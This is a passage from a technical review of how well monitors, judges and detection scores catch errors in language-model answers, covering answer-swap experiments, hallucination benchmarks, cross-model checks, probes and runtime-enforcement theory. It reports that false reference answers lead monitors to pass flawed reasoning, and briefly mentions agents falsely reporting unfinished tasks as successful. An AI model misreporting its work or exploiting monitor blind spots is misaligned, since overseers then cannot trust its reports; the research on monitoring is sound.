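Except in the last row, the figures are averages over the eight monitors. The last row shows a rule that flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the certified one. It flags all 83 solutions with wrong answers but none of the 24 with hidden errors, so it catches 77.6% of the 107 flawed solutions. It also passes 100% of the 130 clean solutions, and averaging the two rates gives 0.888. The rule scores higher than the average monitor without using the reasoning, so a high score with a certified answer can't establish that a monitor checks reasoning well.

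### Where the gain came from

The certified answer raised average recall by 0.299 on solutions with wrong answers. On hidden errors, average recall changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030), which is no evidence that certification helps and doesn't establish that it hurts. The change in recall was 0.382 higher for wrong answers than for hidden errors (interval 0.256 to 0.506), and this difference was positive for all eight monitors.

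Comparing answers takes little skill. Without a reference, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.528, while Fable 5 reached 0.844. Given the certified answer, Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of the solutions with wrong answers and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%. Among solutions with correct answers, where comparison can't help, average balanced accuracy rose only from 0.586 to 0.597. With the answer, the monitors passed more of the clean solutions but also more of the flawed ones.

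The same thing happened when the monitors saw the answer after giving a verdict. They then flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the hidden errors they had previously passed. They also withdrew some flags. Models often change a verdict just because they are asked again, so Yeadon and colleagues subtracted the withdrawal rate of a control in which the monitor reconsidered without seeing the answer. The net withdrawal rate was 41.4 percentage points on clean solutions, where withdrawing is right, and 18.9 points on hidden errors, where the monitor gives up a correct verdict.

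The result for hidden errors is based on only 24 solutions, and the lead author adjudicated a label for 16 of them. The labellers also knew the reference answers, which may have made them overlook subtle errors in solutions that reached the correct answer.

Most of the hidden errors were minor, too. Eight were in exploratory work or were later repaired, seven concerned side claims, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that didn't affect the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of them answered a question about which way a mute on a violin's bridge shifts a certain parameter. The model said "down" because an amplitude decreases, but the parameter was a resonance frequency. The mute's added mass lowers that as well, so the answer was right by luck. Missing errors like these matters little to an operator who cares only about final answers.

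Yeadon and colleagues study hidden errors partly because, as with cheating, an unacceptable process produces an acceptable output. But these were ordinary mistakes and no model was trying to fool a monitor, so the results don't measure how well monitors catch deliberate misbehaviour, the concern of Guan, Wang and colleagues in *Monitoring Monitorability*.

### Changing only the supplied answer

The comparison so far is between different solutions. Errors that lead to a wrong answer may be easier to confirm than errors that don't, whether or not the monitor is given the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran an answer-swap test, in which the solution and the prompt stayed the same and only the "known correct" answer changed. They used seven of the monitors and left out Kimi K3 because its API doesn't allow a temperature of 0, which makes its verdicts more random.

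Suppose a solution concludes that a force is 12 newtons, and the correct answer is 15. In the certified condition, the prompt gives 15 as the known answer. After the swap, it gives 12, so the false reference matches the solution's wrong conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues made this swap for 82 solutions with wrong answers. The share flagged fell by 65.9 percentage points (interval 60.2 to 71.1), leaving it 38.9 points below the share flagged with no reference.

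A reverse test used 50 clean solutions. The prompt presented another model's wrong answer to the same question as correct, so this false reference contradicted the solution's correct conclusion. Flagging rose by 58.0 points (interval 45.1 to 69.9).

This design supports a causal claim because each solution serves as its own control. The difficulty of the question, the length of the solution and the kind of error can't explain the change in flagging, because they stay the same after the swap. In the first swap, the reference goes from true to false and from disagreeing with the conclusion to agreeing with it, so either change could explain why flagging falls. In the second swap, the reference again goes from true to false, but from agreeing to disagreeing, and flagging rises. Agreement between the reference and the conclusion explains both results, while the falsity of the reference alone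 doesn't.

Yeadon and colleagues chose the three main comparisons before running the swaps. They ran the swaps later than the original conditions, so a company could have changed a hosted model in between. But such a change is unlikely to have moved all seven monitors down in one test and up in the other.

A false reference also affected verdicts about particular steps. Without a reference, monitors had pinpointed the first false step in 177 cases. Given the true answer, they passed only two of these solutions, but given the matching false answer, they passed 98, or 55.4%. In the opposite test, monitors newly flagged clean solutions in 199 cases, and in 165 of these they placed the supposed error before the conclusion. A faulty reference can therefore lead a monitor to report a specific error in sound reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues defined both analyses after seeing the main results, which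 makes these analyses more exploratory.

Stronger monitors were no less vulnerable to false reference answers. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of solutions with wrong answers when it had no reference, but only 19.2% when it was given a false reference that matched the solution's answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share dropped from 84.1% to 26.8%.

A monitor can reasonably rely on a reference answer if that answer is sound. In this dataset, 45% of all solutions contain a false step, but only 16% of those with a correct answer do (24 of 154), so a match with a trusted answer is good evidence that the reasoning has no false step. However, the monitor's score then measures both its ability to check an argument and its ability to compare answers, and it can use only the first at serving time.

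The original benchmark contained 16 faulty references that no one had planted. If a model's answer matches a faulty reference, the evaluation resembles the first swap, and a monitor is likely to pass the wrong solution. If the model answers correctly, the evaluation resembles the second swap.

### Locating the error, and reading one step at a time

The certified answer helped monitors locate errors, though less than it helped them detect that a solution was flawed. With the answer, monitors named the exact first false step in 37.9% of flawed solutions, up from 26.1%, and missed the error altogether in 16.5%, down from 38.3%. Many of the extra flags came too late, with the share placed after the first false step rising from 20.9% to 34.7%. Monitors may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion, but the experiment can't confirm this.

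Part of the improvement comes from flagging more often, because each flagged solution gives the monitor a chance to name the right step by chance. Yeadon and colleagues corrected for this with a score on which random placement gets 0 and perfect placement gets 1, and the score still rose from 0.199 to 0.306. The rate of exact location also rose, from 38.2% to 63.2%, on the 19 solutions where the physicists, the model debate and the final label all named the same step, so uncertain labels don't explain the gain either.

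In the step-by-step condition, the monitor received the question and the solution up to the current step, but no reference answer, and judged whether that step introduced an error. Yeadon and colleagues counted the solution as flagged if the monitor flagged any step. This condition is the closest they tested to monitoring a model while it writes, because each decision uses only the question and the steps written so far. Balanced accuracy was 0.614, compared with 0.637 when monitors received the full solution without a reference answer, and monitors missed 42.2% of the flawed solutions.

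The difference of 0.023 can't be attributed to hiding the conclusion alone. The monitor also made one decision per step instead of one per solution, and it was prompted to assume that someone had already checked the earlier steps. Combining the decisions also produces more false alarms on longer solutions. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will flag 40% of clean ten-step solutions. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the clean solutions in this condition, far too many for a system that stops a model whenever the monitor flags a step. Fable 5 flagged only about 3%. Removing just the conclusion from an otherwise complete solution would better isolate its effect.

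### When the judge can't solve the question

Other experiments vary the reference answer given to judges that grade whole answers. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked solutions, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the benchmark MT-Bench. They corrected 15 of MT-Bench's 40 reference answers, all written by GPT-4, because they were wrong or had invalid reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people graded each of the 1,200 responses, marking a response wrong if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of cases with no clear verdict.

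Five of the models then served as judges, grading responses with no reference, with a reference the judge had written itself, or with one written by a person. The table gives their agreement with the human graders as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: own reference | Answered wrongly: human reference |
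|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the human graders on questions it couldn't answer. Those questions are probably harder, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the judges lacked knowledge. But on the same questions, a human-written reference raised kappa to between 0.56 and 0.81, so a judge that had the right answer could grade the responses well. Writing its own reference first helped a judge little or not at all, since a judge that can't solve a question usually writes a wrong reference.

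This matters for any confidence score that depends on a judge. The judge works best on questions it can answer, and if the same model wrote the response, those are the questions where its responses least need checking. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges accepted wrong responses more often when they had written them. All these judges are older models. Newer ones can answer more of the questions, but the difficulty remains for those they still get wrong.

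Krumdick and colleagues also tested bad references, using questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with a human-written reference and 0.46 with none. A random reference from another question gave 0.50, so irrelevant text did no harm. A reference that a person had edited to contain a mistake gave 0.21, mostly because judges rejected correct responses. Yeadon and colleagues report the same from their own earlier experiment, where false reference solutions led judges to mark correct physics work wrong.

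It may be enough for people to verify references written by a model instead of writing their own, though this still takes human work. When people checked references that GPT-4o had written and kept the correct ones, kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human references. These figures are close, given the uncertainty of about 0.06 on each.

The large gains that Krumdick and colleagues found don't conflict with the flat result for hidden errors, because the two studies measure different things. The references that Krumdick and colleagues used included a full line of reasoning, while the monitors in the physics experiment received only a final answer. A worked solution might help a monitor find a false step behind a correct conclusion, but neither study tests this.

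A rubric, which lists what a good response should contain, can also help a judge. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, the correlation between a judge's scores and those of human experts was 0.204 without a rubric and 0.627 with one. A person without financial expertise wrote the prompt used to obtain the quality scores, so an expert's prompt might have reduced the gap.

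### What else the monitor can read

A monitor may also lack the full reasoning, because some providers show only a summary of it. Andres Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied how well a reader can predict whether an answer is correct from different amounts of visible reasoning. According to Yeadon and colleagues, the study found that how much summaries and full reasoning helped depended substantially on whether the reader also saw the prompt and on how capable the reader was. Yeadon and colleagues point out that a reader can do well at predicting correctness across different questions by recognising which ones are hard, without finding any error, so they compared verdicts on the same solution.

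Summaries can also mislead. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a summary may leave out hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which a monitor could use to judge confidence, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. This is a concern about what providers disclose, not an experimental result.

A reader can sometimes check an answer without seeing the full reasoning. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) examines a solution that gives 27 as the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The correct remainder is 3. The full reasoning contains the false claim that 1024 leaves a remainder of 29, when it leaves 1, so a reader knows where to restart the calculation. A summary that mentions only modular arithmetic and the result omits that step. But anyone who has the question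 can calculate the remainder themselves and reject 27, even if they see only the final answer.

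## Benchmark comparisons: how many errors the scores find

Benchmark comparisons hide the correct answer from the detector and use it only for grading, so their results are closer to what a deployed system could achieve. The broadest is OpenHalDet, from June 2026, which covers 17 datasets with tasks ranging from trivia and arithmetic to summaries, programs and calls to software tools. Li and colleagues ran every detector on the same answers from four models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion. They used 60% of each dataset's answers for fitting, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, even programs, by comparing them with references. Li and colleagues excluded refusals.

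The table gives the average AUROC over the 17 datasets for ten of the detectors. Lexical similarity compares the wording of the sampled answers, and SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM are probes on hidden states.

| Detector | Trained on correctness labels | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | No | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Lexical similarity | No | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
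| SelfCheckGPT (embeddings) | No | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | No | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| P(True) | No | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND | Listed as unsupervised | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| PRISM | Yes | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

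For every model, the best detector was a trained probe, either SAPLMA or MIND. The best probe averaged 0.75 to 0.78, and the best detector that needs no training averaged 0.69 to 0.73. The difference was between 0.04 and 0.06 for each model.

Some methods that use hidden states still did poorly. ICR Probe, which also trains on correctness labels, averaged only 0.59 to 0.61, and CCS did worse than perplexity with every model. Probes also need many labels. In a separate trial to measure cost, Li and colleagues used at most 100 answers from each of four datasets, leaving about 60 per dataset for training. SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.82 for LN-Entropy, which needs no labels. On the full versions of the same datasets, SAPLMA had 0.72 and LN-Entropy 0.70. The small trial's figures are imprecise because each dataset had only about 20 test answers, but 60 examples is also little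 data for training a probe.

In the same trial, perplexity took 4.5 seconds to process 100 questions, while most of the methods that sample five extra answers took about 435 seconds. Despite the extra time, SelfCheckGPT beat perplexity only with the smallest of the four models.

### How far to trust the averages

OpenHalDet overstates how well weak detectors perform. For each detector and dataset, it uses the test labels to choose whether a high score means right or wrong, so an AUROC of 0.45 becomes 0.55, and none of the published figures is below 0.5. An operator without labels can't make that choice. The effect is largest on small test sets. HumanEval has 33 test answers for the Llama 3B model, and the published AUROCs are consistent with a split of 10 and 23 between the two classes. With that split, a score with no information would average about 0.59 after its better direction was chosen.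 The published figures also can't be used to check Mason and Anand's finding that models stated higher confidence when fabricating, because an AUROC of 0.3 would appear as 0.7.

Some figures look like copying errors. HaloScope has the same AUROC for the two Llama models on nine of the 17 datasets, to a hundredth of a percentage point. With Qwen3 8B, perplexity and LN-Entropy match on 13 datasets, although perplexity uses the answer shown and LN-Entropy uses the extra samples. The overall pattern doesn't depend on these rows, but small differences between them mean little.

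Sampling error is another reason to ignore small differences. Li and colleagues give 95% intervals for some results with the Llama 3B model. On TriviaQA, with 1,964 test answers, MIND scored 0.86 (interval 0.85 to 0.88) and the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.85 (0.83 to 0.86). On HumanEval, with only 33 answers, P(True) scored 0.87 (0.73 to 0.97), lexical similarity 0.73 (0.54 to 0.89) and PRISM 0.64 (0.40 to 0.84), which can't establish which is best. The intervals also exclude variation from retraining a probe or drawing new samples. In a small comparison of detectors for on-device models, a word-overlap baseline matched methods that need more computation, but again the intervals were wide.

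The task often matters more than the detector. On one-sentence summaries of articles, no detector exceeded 0.70 with any of the four models. On tool calls, in which the model chooses a tool and writes the command for it, SAPLMA reached 0.86 to 0.93. An agent can also fail by leaving a task unfinished and reporting that it succeeded. Detectors for such false reports have reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.95.

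Li and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on seven of the datasets. A probe was still the best detector on science questions, scoring 0.82 to perplexity's 0.81. The benchmark includes no closed models, so it can't show whether these results hold for the most capable systems.

### Asking a second model

A model's token probabilities give little warning of an error when the model assigns the wrong answer a high probability. Gorbett and Jana tested whether having a second model read the answer provides more warning. They used seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters and up to 2,000 questions per dataset. The datasets included MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and TriviaQA, which they ran both with and without a passage to read.

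The table gives mean AUROCs over pairs of models in which the second was more accurate than the first by over five percentage points. In the last row, the second model writes its own answer, and the score is whether it matches the first model's answer.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA, passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| First model's perplexity | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
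| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model's P(True) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy (ten samples) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Match with second model's answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Number of pairs | 13 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

Cross-model perplexity is much better at detecting errors than the first model's entropy on MMLU, but slightly worse on TriviaQA without a passage. Gorbett and Jana suggest that it works best when the error lies in a few specific tokens, such as an option letter. With a free-text answer, the second model may assign a low probability to the wording even if it would give the same answer in different words.

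Matching answers works best on three of the four tests, but it requires the second model to generate an answer. The 0.90 on GSM8K depends heavily on how often that answer is correct. Qwen2.5 7B solved 90% of the problems, so its answers were close to an answer key, and all its pairs had AUROCs above 0.91. An operator who already has Qwen's answer could release it instead of using it to check a weaker model.

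The means hide large differences between model pairs. When OLMo 3 7B answered MMLU questions and Qwen2.5 7B checked them, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for OLMo's own entropy. For the same pair on TriviaQA with a passage, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.47, while cross-model entropy reached 0.84. When Qwen checked Mistral 7B on that dataset, the AUROC was 0.42 for cross-model perplexity and 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. Qwen and Mistral were almost equally accurate there, and Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to gaps in knowledge that both models share.

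To look at confident errors directly, the study sorted answers by which of the two models was right. On MMLU, with OLMo answering and Llama 3 8B checking, the average cross-model perplexity was 154 times as high when only OLMo was wrong as when both were right. OLMo's own entropy was nearly the same in both cases. The ratio exaggerates the difference because a few very improbable tokens can greatly raise an average perplexity, but it is consistent with the high AUROC for this pair (0.82).

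Gorbett and Jana conclude that the second model doesn't have to be stronger for multiple-choice knowledge questions, where a differently trained model of the same size is enough. On MMLU, the AUROC of cross-model perplexity was almost unrelated to the difference in accuracy between the two models (correlation 0.12, p = 0.71), while on TriviaQA it rose with the difference (0.63, p = 0.03). These results come from only 13 pairs that reuse the same seven models, and the checker was never less accurate than the model it checked. Tan and colleagues, in their work on repeated errors, also found that a second model adds information.

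### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement scores rely on a model's answers varying when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Tan and colleagues studied the wrong answers for which this doesn't happen. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if an NLI model found that all 16 answers entailed one another, and inconsistent otherwise.

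In one such error, a model asked for the lightest widely used structural metal answered aluminium every time. The correct answer is magnesium, but several websites also give aluminium. Another model confused a new moon with a full moon. Tan and colleagues suspect that misconceptions in the training data cause some of these errors, but they couldn't inspect the data to check.

They counted both kinds of error for nine models. The figures below are for six of them on TriviaQA.

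| Model | Repeated errors | Varying errors | Repeated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Larger models make fewer errors overall, but repeated errors don't fall in the same way. From Qwen2.5 14B to 72B, varying errors drop by more than a third, while repeated errors stay at about 4,800. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern on SciQ, a set of science questions. They expect repeated errors to persist as models grow, but the models tested are from 2024, and no other comparison here repeats the count on newer ones.

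Each test set used to compare the detectors contained only one kind of error, with an equal number of correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across two datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Score | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
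| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probes on two models, same dataset | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, which is the most confident score possible. A correct answer can at best tie with it. If 90% of correct answers also have zero entropy and the other 10% vary a little, AUROC is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, because each tie counts as half. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the model keeps giving the same answer.

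The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those scores to fail. Token probabilities do little better than chance on repeated errors, and even probes trained on the same dataset lose about 0.10 on average. Tan and colleagues used the same number of errors for training in both cases, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the loss. Hidden states seem to distinguish repeated errors from correct answers less clearly, though still far better than agreement does.

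An ordinary benchmark contains both kinds of error, so a detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on the two kinds, weighted by how common each kind is. A detector with an AUROC of 0.45 on repeated errors and 0.91 on varying ones has an overall AUROC of 0.89 if 5% of errors are repeated, but 0.76 if 32% are, as for Llama 3.1 70B. The overall AUROC falls even though the detector does equally well on each kind of error in both cases. A high AUROC for an agreement score on a small model is therefore weak evidence of how well the score will work on a larger one.

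A second model can help because models often repeat different errors. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5 7B had repeated an error and checked how often five other models repeated the same error. The rates were 5% to 14% on TriviaQA and 13% to 29% on SciQ, where Qwen2.5 14B had the highest rate.

They therefore trained a second probe, on the hidden states of another model as it reads the answer, and combined the two scores:

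$$s=(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{second}}.$$

The combined score used a weight $\lambda$ chosen on validation data, though a fixed 0.5 also worked well. For repeated errors made by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, it raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.84 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen as the second model, and to 0.88 with Llama 3.1 70B. Part of the larger gain may arise because Llama can answer more of the questions correctly. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the small advantage it reports for using a different model family needs confirmation.

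### What internal signals add

Gulati and Wunder compare $p(\text{YES})$ with their attention-head probe, which uses the same judging pass. They test both scores in six settings, using three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH.

With a review budget of 5% of answers, the probe caught more errors than $p(\text{YES})$ in all six comparisons. The gain in error recall ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and reviewers can check 50, the median gain means catching about seven more errors, which lowers the error rate among released answers by 0.8 percentage points.

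The six gains aren't directly comparable. If half of all answers are wrong, a 5% budget can catch at most 10% of the errors, so no detector could gain more than 10 points. A gain of 22.5 points is possible only if at most 22% of answers are wrong. A small gain can therefore reflect a high error rate instead of a weak probe.

For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, comparing AUROCs didn't establish a difference between the probe and $p(\text{YES})$, but the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors at a 5% budget. AUROC averages over all budgets, so a better ordering among the lowest-scoring answers can have little effect on it. No other study here compares the two scores at a fixed budget. Both datasets are also older than the models, which may have seen the problems in training.

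The probe's advantage depends on having labels from the same setting. When Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on a second, it had a lower AUROC than a probe trained on the second. This held for all three models and in both directions. However, the numerical precision of the models' weights and the limit on response length also differed between the datasets, so the drop can't be attributed to the questions alone.

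Tan and colleagues found a similar loss when they moved probes between TriviaQA and SciQ. AUROC fell in 14 of 16 comparisons, and the average loss was about 0.02 for varying errors and 0.06 for repeated ones. Both datasets have short factual questions, so the loss could be larger between less similar tasks. Since two groups found the loss with different probes, the need to check a probe on the target data is better established than the exact size of the probe's benefit.

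A probe may also repeat information that the output already contains. If the model gives its wrong answers lower probabilities, a probe can predict correctness by detecting that uncertainty in the activations. In a preprint covering 14 models, Carmichael found that controlling for output confidence removed about 60% of the raw probe signal, so the remaining 40% would be information that output confidence didn't capture. Dey and colleagues found less benefit from hidden states, which clearly improved on the full set of option probabilities in only two of eight comparisons. Comparing a probe only with chance therefore overstates what access to the model's internals adds.

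### Spending computation instead of reviewers' time

A system can also send doubtful questions for more computation. In Gulati and Wunder's version, the model solves each selected question $k$ more times and the most common answer replaces the original. For question $i$, let $\gamma_i$ be +1 if this turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if nothing changes. If the system selects a set $\mathcal{A}$ of the $N$ questions, accuracy becomes

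$$\mathrm{Acc}(\mathcal{A})=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{greedy}}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}}\gamma_i.$$

Suppose that solving all of 1,000 questions again would repair 80 answers and break 20. Solving 100 of them again, chosen at random, would repair eight answers and break two on average, a net gain of six. A perfect selection of 100 would gain 80. A detector that selects 100 questions should therefore be measured by how many correct answers it gains beyond six.

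Finding errors isn't quite the right goal when choosing which questions to sample more. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, a majority vote will return it again, so $\gamma_i$ is 0. A detector that is good at finding these repeated errors would direct extra samples to questions that instead need a human or a different model.

Gulati and Wunder tested this in two experiments on GSM8K with a 10% budget. Selecting questions with the probe beat random selection with the same budget in both experiments, but it beat selection by $p(\text{YES})$ only for the weaker judge. The evidence for internal signals is therefore less clear here than for review.

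Gorbett and Jana instead send doubtful questions to the second model. They measure how much of the accuracy difference between the two models this recovers, averaged over all possible shares of questions sent. Random selection scores 0.5 under their formula, since sending a random 30% of questions recovers 30% of the difference, although they state that it scores 0. Cross-model perplexity scored 0.80 on MMLU, far above random selection, and 0.63 on GSM8K, modestly above it. The first model's entropy scored 0.55 on MMLU and 0.58 on GSM8K.

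### Why rankings change between studies

The studies sometimes report very different results for methods with the same name. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.79 in Li and colleagues' benchmark and averaged 0.80 in Gorbett and Jana's version without a passage. Tan and colleagues measured 0.91 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.44 to 0.52 on repeated ones. Li and colleagues drew five samples at a temperature of 1.0 and weighted them by probability, while Tan and colleagues drew ten at 0.5. Much of the spread arises because Tan and colleagues also separated the errors by type.

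How well P(True) works depends strongly on the model and the prompt. In OpenHalDet, where each model judged its own answers, it was the best of the training-free detectors for both Qwen3 models. But it was close to chance on three of Gorbett and Jana's four tests, where a different model judged the answers. Task format also matters. For Qwen3 8B, P(True) averaged 0.77 on question answering, compared with 0.67 for perplexity, but on a multilingual multiple-choice test it scored 0.54, compared with 0.60 for perplexity.

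Longer answers make token averages harder to interpret, because far more of the tokens come from the reasoning than from the conclusion. In Gorbett and Jana's tests, the first model's perplexity had a mean AUROC of only 0.53 on GSM8K, where responses include the working, but perplexity reached 0.67 to 0.77 on the same problem set in OpenHalDet. Answer length alone can't explain that difference. The models also differ, Gorbett and Jana cut responses off at 256 tokens, and OpenHalDet's choice of score direction can only raise its figures.

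Results also differ for stated confidence. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, which studied Gemma, it did almost as well as token probability (0.74 against 0.76). In OpenHalDet, it trailed perplexity by 0.05 to 0.09 for all four models, and Mason and Anand found that higher stated confidence went with more errors. The evidence slightly favors token probabilities where they are available, but it isn't enough to predict reliably how well a new model will rate its own answers.

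The best score depends on how the operator will use it. On TriviaQA without a passage, the first model's entropy was slightly better than cross-model perplexity at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.77 against 0.76). But cross-model perplexity was better at choosing which questions to hand to the second model, recovering an average of 0.68 of the difference in accuracy, compared with 0.63 for entropy. Handing over a question helps only if the second model answers it correctly. Cross-model perplexity is high when the second model assigns a low probability to the first model's answer, and in those cases the second model often gives a better answer.

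## Enforcing a score while a model is answering

A running system has to act on each score, for example by stopping the model or calling a person, while a benchmark only ranks finished answers. The theory of when software can enforce a rule on another program is older than language models. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule, as firewalls do.

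### Rules that a monitor can enforce

One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program at its next attempt to send.

Schneider proves that such monitors can enforce a rule only if it is a *safety property*, which means that nothing bad happens at any point. A safety property meets three conditions:

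- The rule judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

One such rule stops the model when the score falls below 0.6. If the scores after three steps are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.55, the third triggers the stop, whatever the model would have written next. The software must also be able to compute the score from the part of the answer generated so far. It can compute a running average of token probabilities this way, but not an average over the whole answer.

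If a rule requires only the finished answer to average at least 0.6, the system can hold the answer back until it is complete and release it only if it meets that threshold. Stopping when the running average falls to 0.55 would enforce a stricter rule and discard some acceptable answers, because the average could still climb back to 0.65.

"Never give a wrong answer" also looks like a safety property, since showing a wrong answer is a bad event that happens at a definite moment. But Schneider notes that monitors can't enforce every safety property. As Basin et al. (2012) restate his findings, it must also be possible to determine from the observed actions whether the program complies. In the earlier example of the chief executive replaced on Wednesday, the right and wrong answers look identical, so a monitor must release both or block both. Blocking every answer would satisfy the rule, but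 the monitor would then never release a right answer. A calculator can check the answer to 17 × 24, so the rule is enforceable for that question.

Some monitors can do more than stop a program. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), a paper on industrial control computers, describes the *edit automata* of Ligatti and colleagues, which can suppress, insert or replace actions. In a language-model system, such a monitor could remove a sentence, add a warning or substitute a refusal. This gives the operator more ways to respond to errors but does not help detect them.

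Some rules can't be decided from any amount of observed text. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, describes monitors that return "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the rule, "false" if every continuation breaks it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A rule is *monitorable* if every partial run has some continuation that leads to a definite verdict. "The model eventually corrects every mistake" isn't monitorable if the text has no length limit, because the model might always correct an earlier mistake or make a new one. In one collection of typical software specifications, 43 of 97 rules always gave "inconclusive".

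A deadline removes this difficulty. The rule "The model corrects every mistake within 50 tokens" is broken once a mistake has gone uncorrected for 50 tokens, though the monitor still has to recognise mistakes. In Fischer's alternative, the monitor predicts whether the rule will hold and reports a confidence level that grows over a long run. This method also assumes that the monitor can observe the conditions the rule mentions, so the monitor still needs another way to tell whether the model is correct.

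### What the monitor's view must preserve

A monitor usually receives only part of what happens in a system. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives a condition for when that part is enough. Let $\tau$ be the record of everything that has happened so far, $\mathrm{obs}(\tau)$ the part that reaches the monitor, and $b(\tau)$ the correct verdict under the rule. A monitor that always gives the correct verdict exists exactly when, for any two possible records $\tau$ and $\tau'$,

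$$\mathrm{obs}(\tau)=\mathrm{obs}(\tau')\;\Longrightarrow\; b(\tau)=b(\tau').$$

If two records look the same to the monitor but require different verdicts, the monitor must get one of them wrong. If no such pair exists, the monitor could judge every record correctly by using a table that lists the correct verdict for each view.

Suppose a system rounds scores to one decimal before passing them on. Scores of 0.58 and 0.62 both arrive as 0.6, but a rule that stops the model below 0.6 should stop it only for the first, so the view is insufficient. A single bit recording whether the original score was below 0.6 would be sufficient, even though it contains much less information. Dropping events can also make a view insufficient. If a rule stops the model after two low scores within six steps, removing steps from the record changes which scores appear within six steps of each other.

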